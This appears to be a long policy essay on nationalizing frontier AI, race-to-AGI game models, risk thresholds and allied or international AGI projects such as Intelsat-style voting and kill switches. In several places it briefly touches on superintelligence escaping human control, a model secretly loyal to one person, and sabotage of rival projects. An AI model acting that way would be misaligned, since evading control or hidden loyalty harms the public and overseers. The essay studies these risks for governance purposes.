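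Documents in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) show that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". There are innocent reasons to want one. A bomb disposal team, for example, needs a model that will discuss explosives. But refusals are also one of the few limits on a model's use that work without anyone at the company monitoring it.

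### What ownership would take away

The government can weaken a company's veto without owning the company. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Company leaders willing to lose $500 million to keep a restriction would give up a $200 million contract, but they would drop the restriction if a blacklisting would cost them $2 billion. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would face this choice. In its petition for rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

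Nationalization would go further, because no private company would be left to refuse and then sue. Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because the Constitution protects a private company's speech from the government. A government laboratory has no such rights against the government. Its scientists would also have less protection than a private company. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, and a scientist who spoke publicly about a classified project could go to prison.

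The public would also learn less if the government owned the laboratory. Amodei published his refusal and the lawsuit brought the emails into court, which is how Americans found out that the Pentagon wanted no company limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Inside a government laboratory, the same disagreement could have ended with a memo the public never saw. The Pentagon's argument depends on democratic control, which voters cannot exercise over disputes they don't know about.

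Government ownership might later add military uses by changing what developers build. Anthropic trains Claude mainly for programmers, businesses and other civilian customers, then adapts it for the military. A government that paid for the training could start with the military's needs, for example by building models small and reliable enough to run inside a weapon. Much would depend on which agency was in charge, but even a civilian agency could build for the military, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it built and tested nuclear bombs.

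Congress could set limits that would apply no matter who owned the model. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court, welcomed Lin's ruling but complained that Americans' privacy should not depend on private negotiations between the military and an AI company. A law against buying Americans' data without a warrant would bind the Pentagon whether it used Claude, Grok or a model of its own. Such a law would have a natural constituency because the people it protected could vote. A law to keep unreliable autonomous weapons off the battlefield would mostly protect foreigners, so its supporters would have to persuade Congress by pointing to the danger to American troops.

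## A US government AGI project and its foreign rivals

Most proposals for an American government AGI project start from rivalry with China. Their supporters believe that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could dominate all the others, and that the United States should not leave the contest to private companies. The decision rule represents the expected advantage of winning as the rivalry gain, R. A government would count its citizens' lives, which a company need not do, but R would also give it an additional reason to take risks.

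### From contracts to direct control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a US government AGI project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would take charge of AGI by about 2027 or 2028, because no startup could handle superintelligence. He thought the laboratories would probably join forces under government direction, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin build weapons for the Pentagon, rather than be bought outright. He also expected the main researchers to move to a secure site.

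*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But the commission mainly wanted to give AI and cloud companies long-term contracts, funding and priority when they ordered supplies. Shareholders would still have owned the companies, so despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the programme would not have been nationalization.

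*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a single project under direct federal control, without arguing for or against it. The president might be able to create one with the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The government would compel companies to accept contracts and would take control of the supply of computing power, so that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. The companies would continue to exist in name only. It is disputed whether the act gives the president this much power.

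The design includes several checks that the Atomic Energy Commission lacked when it ran the nuclear tests. Congress would create a board of technical experts that could block new training runs. Both leaders and technical staff could order an emergency pause, and staff could object anonymously through a representative. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which the US uses to alert the president to threats. Such warnings used to take about nine and a half hours to arrive, but within a year of CRITIC's introduction they took under an hour.

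Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leaders to stay willing to abandon the race if they can't make the technology safe. That would be hard for leaders the government had hired to win the race.

The 2026 case for nationalization on Schneier on Security, by contrast, was for taking over failing companies to serve the public, not to beat China. Such a project would have less reason to hurry than one Congress set up to win a race.

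### A share of the profits

The government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Senator Bernie Sanders, usually an opponent of the president, supported the deal because taxpayers would share in any profits. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

A stake like this in an AI company would do little for safety. The earlier company, worth $1 trillion, accepts up to a 10% chance of catastrophe for a gain of $100 billion. If the government buys a tenth of its shares, the managers still compare $100 billion with $1 trillion, so their limit is still 10%. The government will count its citizens' lives, but the managers make the decision. The government already takes 21% of corporate profits in federal tax, and this has not made companies count harm to the public.

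The stake could make the government a more lenient regulator. If a safety rule cut the company's value by a fifth, the Treasury would lose $20 billion on its shares. If each life is valued at $10 million, saving 2,000 Americans would make up for that loss, but the budget would show only the loss.

Control matters more than the size of the stake. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which gives it no share of the profits but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI company could let the president veto dangerous training runs, but it would make the company safer only if the president did so.

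### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of an AI race. Its n teams could be companies or countries. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

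A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, since the extra danger matters only if it wins. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

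s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. When everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e before the second team would benefit from undercutting it.

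The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Here more enmity and more teams both add danger, but more teams can reduce it when capability matters much more than cutting corners. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on safety, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

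Nationalization would reduce the number of teams, but it could raise the enmity between them. In the first version of the model, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so going from five teams to two makes the race safer only if enmity grows by a factor of less than 2.5. The chance of disaster is 33% with five companies and an enmity of 0.3, but 50% with two governments and an enmity of 1.

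Enmity would probably be higher between governments than between companies. Google's shareholders would hate to lose to OpenAI, but they could still take the medicines OpenAI's AI discovered, while a government might expect its rival to use victory to subjugate it. But the model assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams. Today's race includes American and Chinese companies, so merging the American ones would remove the milder rivalries among them and leave the most bitter one, between the two countries.

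A merger would also pool chips and researchers, which the model leaves out. With public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5, doubling the gap between the best two teams from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 40% to 80%. If enmity doubles too, safety stays at 40%.

In an early draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relax two of the assumptions. First, luck can let the weaker team win, which usually makes the race safer because cutting corners brings less advantage. Second, the loser's AI can also cause harm, which makes the race more dangerous, partly because each side leaves safety to the other. They also find that public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than secrecy unless small leads are decisive, which counts against a classified project.

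### Ending the race at home

Newer models suggest that a single owner could make the race among American companies much slower and safer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that start with AI able to automate machine learning engineering and work towards AI that outperforms top human experts at everything. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a single rule sets their pace to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the 4.1% is not a forecast.

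The laboratories in this model race for two reasons. Each wants the prize for finishing first, and each counts only its own share of the industry's losses from a catastrophe. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the difference between the two catastrophe risks, but removing it second closes less. This supports Trout's view that racing distorts companies' decisions more than their limited ability to pay damages does. It also helps the case for nationalization, since a single owner would have no domestic competitor to beat.

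A binding speed limit would do the same without a change of owner. Voluntary promises have not included one. In late September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which requires safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not restrict speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

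Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that more competitors make the race riskier. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris summary (2026) that a company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in the race and hope to win.

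The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports some public ownership, but not the kind Aschenbrenner proposes. In it, a government project that put safety before speed could lead private competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, by contrast, rivals slow down only partly when one laboratory holds back. A public laboratory built to beat China would not be the cautious entrant that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

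### How much fear of defeat is worth

The earlier example left out rivalry. A US government that counted every American and no foreigners would value the loss from everyone dying at $3.4 quadrillion, and would accept about a 0.3% risk of it for $10 trillion in domestic benefits.

Now suppose delaying the project would raise China's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and the government considers a Chinese win as bad as losing 5% of the nation's value, or $170 trillion. The rivalry gain is 10% of $170 trillion, or $17 trillion. The highest acceptable risk becomes $27 trillion divided by $3.4 quadrillion, or about 0.8%.

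| How bad a defeat would be | Added chance of defeat from delay | R | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry | None | $0 | 0.3% |
| 5% of the nation's value | 10 points | $17 trillion | 0.8% |
| 50% | 10 points | $170 trillion | 5.3% |
| 50% | 20 points | $340 trillion | 10.3% |
| 100% | 20 points | $680 trillion | 20.3% |

The government reaches the private company's limit of 10% when G + R is $340 trillion, which requires an extreme view of defeat. Losing half the nation's value would mean losing $5 million per American, which by this measure is as bad as half the population dying. With a milder view of defeat, the government remains much more cautious than the company, even though its limit has more than doubled.

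Katzke and Futerman give an example close to the last row. The United States thinks that its superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, accepting a 10% chance of killing all its citizens even though it counts them fully.

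Rivalry also makes the weight a government gives foreigners matter again. Without rivalry, a government often makes the same decision about a worldwide harm whether or not it counts foreigners. With an R of $17 trillion and a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, a government that ignores foreigners will go ahead, but giving them a weight above about 0.025 is enough to stop it, because they would share the catastrophe and most would gain little from an American victory. Some allies might value that victory highly, which would raise the weight needed.

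The calculation changes if the rival thinks the same way. Suppose there are two countries of equal size, each able to speed up its project at a 0.7% risk of killing everyone. Speeding up brings $10 trillion in benefits and shifts the chance of defeat by 10 points in the country's favour. The results for the United States are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | $0 | −$40.8 trillion |
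| US speeds up | +$3.2 trillion | −$37.6 trillion |

The United States ends up $3.2 trillion better off by speeding up, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both speed up and end up $37.6 trillion worse off than if neither had, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also describes the AI race this way and adds another reason for haste, which is that defeat seems immediate while the danger from a badly controlled system lies in the future.

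### Is there a race to win?

The value of R depends on what a Chinese victory would mean. The Strategist's *How to win the artificial general intelligence race and not end humanity* lists some possibilities. Chinese intelligence could automate its search for software flaws, officials could get superhuman advice on military and foreign policy, and companies could sell AGI services abroad with hidden back doors. These harms are serious but far from the complete dominance that Aschenbrenner predicted.

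An article in Lawfare disputes the idea of a race. It argues that military AI has no finish line, since each side keeps adding capabilities, and that rivals quickly copy what the leader discovers. If so, spending heavily to get ahead may also speed up China's progress. But a short lead could still be valuable if AI began to improve itself very quickly, as Aschenbrenner expected.

It is also unclear how hard China is trying to reach superintelligence first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little public sign that it wants to, and they don't see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the claim that China is racing for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Technology companies, which benefit from lighter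 regulation, have used this claim in their lobbying.

The Chinese government directs some AI development, but the following measures do not amount to a single state project to build AGI. In January 2025 it helped set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Its "AI Plus" plan that August was mostly about using AI in industry, science and public services. News reports in 2025 also described limits on foreign travel by some staff at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, which suggests that officials were worried about losing secrets.

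Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that opponents of a pause point to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But Alibaba is a private company, so its plans are weak evidence of what the state wants. A secret government programme could also exist with little public evidence.

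If China is barely racing, a US project can only slightly reduce the chance of defeat. A reduction of 2 percentage points instead of 10 would lower R to $3.4 trillion and the acceptable risk to about 0.4%. But an American crash programme might persuade China to start its own, which would then justify the fear behind the American one.

### Would China let the project finish?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that a state that feared a rival's superintelligence would probably sabotage the project. It might start by spying and corrupting training runs, then attack power supplies or data centres if that failed. They hoped the threat of sabotage would deter every country from trying to dominate the others. They opposed an American Manhattan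 Project for AGI because China would detect it.

Katzke and Futerman strengthen the argument by accepting an assumption of people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, it could also destroy China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which would give China a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project was complete. Good security does not solve this problem, because China has more reason to use force if it can't keep up by stealing the work.

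There are good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and that the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. They still think a state might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States itself risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba.

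Even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war could outweigh the $17 trillion rivalry gain. If each life is valued at $10 million, a nuclear war that killed 100 million Americans would be a $1 quadrillion loss. A government project that raised the chance of such a war by 1.7 percentage points would therefore cancel the entire gain. A private company's project could also provoke an attack, but China would have more reason to fear one that the US military openly directed.

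### What a larger lead could buy

Supporters of a government project have a good reply to the argument that racing is dangerous. A country can stop to make its AI safe only if it is far ahead of its rivals. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson can't tell whether a single project would increase or reduce the US lead over China. Pooling Western computing power could speed up the American project now and so reduce the pressure to race later. But China might pool its own resources in response, try harder to steal the models or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project.

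The value of a lead depends partly on how much the follower learns from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, those discoveries run out, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. The 12 months is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, and the 81% follows from it, so neither is a measurement of China.

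Gan assumes, again following the AI Futures Project, that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Nobody knows whether a year would help that much. If only the leader slows down, and does so late, the follower can catch up when both have very capable systems. In Gan's example, some domestic safety rules of this kind reduce the danger from the leader but increase the danger to the world as a whole.

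A government would have more reason than a company to use its lead for safety. Suppose that pausing for a month would cut the risk of killing everyone from 1% to 0.95%. The pause would be worth $1.7 trillion to a government that counts its citizens' lives, but only $500 million to a company worth $1 trillion. However, fear of defeat by a rival would make the government less willing to pause. If defeat would cost $170 trillion, the government would pause only if doing so added less than 1 percentage point to the chance of losing. That threshold falls to 0.1 percentage points if defeat would cost half the total value of its citizens' lives.

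Leaders also have to want to stop development. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed they would, while the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. Forethought adds that pausing might be politically harder for a project meant to beat China, even with a longer lead.

### Victory could lower the home weight

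So far the government in the example has counted harms to every American fully, but it might stop doing so if the project succeeds. Selectorate theory holds that leaders look after the people whose support they need. If that is right, a president with superintelligence might need far fewer soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and so have less reason to care what happened to them.

Katzke and Futerman think that even a well-controlled superintelligence could end American democracy, because the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A rushed, secret project would give the public little chance to prevent this. Forethought considers power concentration the main reason to oppose a single project. Competing laboratories have experts who could detect a model secretly loyal to one person, and they must sell their best systems to stay in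 business. Contracts with several companies could let the government protect its secrets without giving one group all the power.

Hadshar and Davidson think centralization is probably harmful on balance, but they aren't confident. They say they could be wrong if regulators can't restrain several companies or if only a single project can protect its models from theft. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% would have more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for a slower race.

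### When rivals might hold back

The prisoner's dilemma depends on the risk being small enough. In the two-country example, when the risk is 0.7%, each side speeds up. At 1%, the United States' expected loss from speeding up is $34 trillion and its gain is only $27 trillion, so it holds back no matter what its rival does.

Katzke and Futerman describe a third possibility, a "trust dilemma", in which each country wants to hold back if the other does and race if the other races. The example becomes a trust dilemma if the risks overlap. Suppose the United States would add a 1% risk of disaster by racing alone, but only 0.5% if its rival were already racing, since the rival might cause the same disaster anyway. It would then lose $7 trillion by racing alone and gain $10 trillion by joining a race. Both countries would prefer that nobody raced, and each would hold back if it were confident enough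 that the other would too.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the possible disaster is the same for every competitor, whoever deploys first, so it doesn't affect the decision to wait or deploy. Making the disaster worse therefore doesn't make anyone more careful.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result because the competitors in their model can affect the danger. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A leader that pauses reduces the risk, at least until its rival catches up. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm's fear of disaster can sustain a slower pace without government intervention.

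With a constant yearly danger λ, moving at the speed of safety research is better for both firms than racing forever if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full racing speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms race. If g is 0.5 and profits grow by 4% a year, the firms should prefer the slower pace once the danger reaches 2% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted society's losses. This is the best theoretical argument for government ownership, because a government would count at least its own citizens' losses. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when competitors can hide new capabilities for longer, as a classified project would. They think their results might apply to the United States and China, though they did not include a military prize for winning.

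Roussel and colleagues assume that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When two states are almost level and fear defeat more than loss of control, both race. If losing control would be harmful enough, both pause. Between these cases, they may need to trust each other in order to pause, or the leader may pause while the weaker state gambles on overtaking it. An American project with a large lead could therefore stop safely only if China also feared losing control, or was too far behind to catch up.

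Countries could agree to pause together, but the agreement would become harder to keep as computing power grew. In Gan's example, the follower could catch up with a paused leader in 12 months at the start of the agreement, but in 5.7 months two years later, because it would have more chips. Each side would then have less time to respond to cheating and would have to spend more on monitoring. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

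These dates depend on the assumed payoffs, but they are well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China. Inspectors might find it easier to watch one declared government project in each country than a dozen companies. But they would still need access, and a government that built the project to gain a military advantage would have good reason to keep them out.

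## An AGI project owned by several countries

A government that gives foreigners little weight might have to consider more of them if it shared its AGI project with their governments. The United States could bring in its allies, or other countries could build a project without it. Either way, the people of each member country gain protection only if their government can stop the others from taking a risk.

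### How many people the owners represent

The United States alone represents about 4% of the world's people. It has defence treaties with the 31 other members of NATO and with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Australia and Thailand. The table leaves out its looser treaty with much of Latin America.

| Owners | People | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | 4% |
| United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | 760 million | 9% |
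| United States and its 36 treaty allies | 1.4 billion | 17% |
| United States, its allies and China | 2.8 billion | 34% |
| United States, its allies, China and India | 4.2 billion | 52% |

China would add more people than all 36 allies combined, while New Zealand would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the share of the world's population represented. A project without China and India could include dozens of countries and still represent a small minority of the people it might harm.

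For a worldwide harm, however, the voting rules matter more than the number of members. In the earlier example, the US government would accept up to a 1 in 340 chance of killing everyone if Americans gained $29,400 each. Suppose people in the allied countries would gain only $10,000 each, so that by the same rule their governments would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the allies can only give advice, the project will accept a risk of up to 1 in 340, as the United States would alone. If one ally has a veto, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000, which also benefits people in countries outside the project. Adding a second ally with the same gain and the same veto would not lower the limit further.

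Membership matters more when a harm would fall on only one country. If a system endangered only Indonesians, no other government would have much reason to object. Even as a member, Indonesia could be outvoted, but a veto would let it make the others fix the system or compensate it for the risk.

Vetoes can also make a project more dangerous. A veto over starting a training run makes the project more cautious, but if any member can block a decision to stop a run, the most reckless member can keep it going.

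### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and Western technology companies. It would buy the newest chips, train a frontier model at a secure American site, and expand only if this went well. Eventually chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership, so private developers would have to join it or build smaller models.

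Belfield ranks this against a private project and a national one, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A private project ranks last on safety because companies face market pressure and do not have to count the harm they cause to others. It also ranks last on legitimacy, because nobody elected its owners, and on security, because a state can impose stricter controls on staff and buildings. A national project is the worst at avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. Other states may fear that its owner will use AI against them, and its leaders could use it against their own democracy. A project owned by several allied countries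 would have a clearer lead and so less need to hurry, and it would be harder to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack in secret, but this kind of project would be the hardest to set up.

These ranks are Belfield's judgement and aren't based on measurements. They also don't show how far apart the options are. Adding up the ranks, with all seven properties weighted equally, gives the allied project 10 and the private and national projects 16 each. By this ranking, nationalization without allies is not clearly better than private ownership.

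The allied project's high rank for safety depends partly on having several decision-makers, but Belfield expects it to have only one. He thinks consensus, majority voting or votes weighted by contributions would lead to gridlock or to the other members outvoting the United States. He thinks the United States would more likely notify or consult the other members and then decide alone. It would count harms to their citizens only because their governments could leave the project.

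That threat is strongest at the beginning. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence, and the data centres would be on American soil. Once the project had trained its model, a departing ally could lose access while the Americans kept the model. Belfield considers sending copies to licensed organisations in member countries, which would strengthen those countries' position.

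### Votes on the Intelsat model

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving the allies votes. The nine founding members would be those in the second row of the population table. Five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan could join later, but not as a founder, because its presence might keep China out. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project.

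The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the votes, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Later members could buy another 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. On those decisions, the 420 million people in the other founding countries would have no more protection than if the project were wholly American. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the other eight founders could therefore block a deployment.

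The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* omits the requirement for founders to agree, which could let the United States make every major decision alone. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and only the founders' equity carried votes, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, and that 78% would be enough to decide any major question.

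Hardware could protect the allies if they were outvoted. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The model would be encrypted, with part of the key in each founding country, so unlocking it would require two-thirds of those countries to agree. A kill switch is in effect a veto, and Forethought concedes that the US government might not accept one. The note's author has also become more hesitant about an international project since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what people intend.

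The voting rules come from Intelsat, the international organisation that built a worldwide satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in 1964, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, so the United States needed some European support. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra votes required fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then proceed without Europe. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40%.

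The United States could have built Intelsat's satellite system alone. It shared control largely because it was competing with the Soviet Union for the support of developing countries, which would have been harder to win over if it had imposed a system on them. Rivalry can therefore give a government a reason to include foreigners as well as a reason to ignore harm to them. But Intelsat's members voted on budgets and satellites, not on whether to risk one another's lives, and their armed forces used separate satellites. Voting power also depended on telephone traffic, so countries with few telephones had little say.

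### CERN and the F-35

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shares power more equally. Each member state has one vote in its council, which decides most questions by simple majority. The United States is not a member, so it has no vote. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Those rules suit physics, but a frontier AI project could not publish a model that helps people break into computers.

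Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter is a better comparison because it is a secret military technology that the United States developed with allies. Partners joined at one of three tiers, depending on how much they paid. Their tier affected what technology they received, which contracts their companies could bid for and how soon they got aircraft.

| Project | Who decided | Who got access | What happened in a dispute |
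|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 to 1973 | The US, with some allied votes for important decisions | Members got satellite service and technical data | After 60 days, some decisions needed fewer allied votes |
| CERN | Member states, with one vote each | Everyone can read the results | The council tries to settle it, then the International Court of Justice |
| F-35 | Mainly the US | Partners got aircraft but not the full source code | The US expelled Turkey in 2019 |

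Britain, the only top-tier partner in the F-35 programme, threatened in 2006 to pull out unless it could operate and maintain its aircraft independently. It signed up later that year after receiving assurances, which supports Belfield's view that the option to leave gives allies influence. But in 2009 the United States said it would not give any partner the software's source code. Turkey had invested more than $1 billion when the United States removed it from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system. An ally in an American AI project could also pay for years and then lose access over an unrelated dispute.

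### A project without the United States or China

Other countries could instead build frontier AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposed this to "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and some computing power but too little to compete alone. It warned that a country relying on American or Chinese AI could lose its access. Seven months later, the US order against Anthropic cut off foreign users of two Claude models.

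The bridge powers would start far behind. In October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, nearly 14 times as much as the other six members of the G7 combined. The blueprint projects that a leading chip cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028. Several rich countries could afford that together, but a leading developer may need more than one cluster. The case for the project is stronger on talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, although many of them might not want to move.

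Abecassis and colleagues leave the voting rules to the founding members. They want members to share costs and benefits fairly and to give the project's managers enough independence to act quickly, but these aims could conflict if a member thought a training run was too dangerous.

Owning a project would give these countries secure access to AI, but no say over the American and Chinese projects that might harm them. It would also add another competitor to the race. Under the blueprint, the project would ideally concentrate on reliability and encourage others to do the same. It might, especially since it could be useful to its members without winning the race. But the blueprint also says members would gain stronger military capabilities, which could draw the project into the same rivalry.

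### What foreign shareholders would protect

Countries can also share ownership without running a project together. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AGI companies. If the companies were American, the US government would regulate them but promise not to nationalize them. Even citizens of rival states could invest, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country.

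Bostrom's case is partly about fairness, since an American state project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. He compares such a project with global share ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Ownership of shares in the world's companies has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of 0.96. Global share ownership is slightly more equal by this measure, but the poorest people would own almost nothing under either arrangement.

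A share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits, so it gives the company's managers reason to care about a disaster's effect on the share price, but not about the owner's death. Suppose a country's citizens own 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, and the company's AI kills 100,000 of them. At $10 million a life, the country loses $1 trillion. If the accident cuts the company's value by 1%, the country's shareholders lose $500 million, or 1/2,000 as much.

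Shareholders care about their own lives, and Bostrom expects an AGI company to pay more attention than usual to interests other than money. Small investors might want the company to be very cautious, but they have little say. Suppose a disaster would cost each investor their shares and their life, which they value at $10 million. An investor with $1,000 in shares gains $100 from a project that raises the share price by 10%, and should accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. An investor with $1 billion in shares gains $100 million and stands to lose $1.01 billion, so would accept a chance of nearly 10%. Votes are proportional to shares, so the larger investor has a million times as many votes as the smaller one.

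Unequal voting rights could make this worse. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some 1,000. If founders held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would control 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely.

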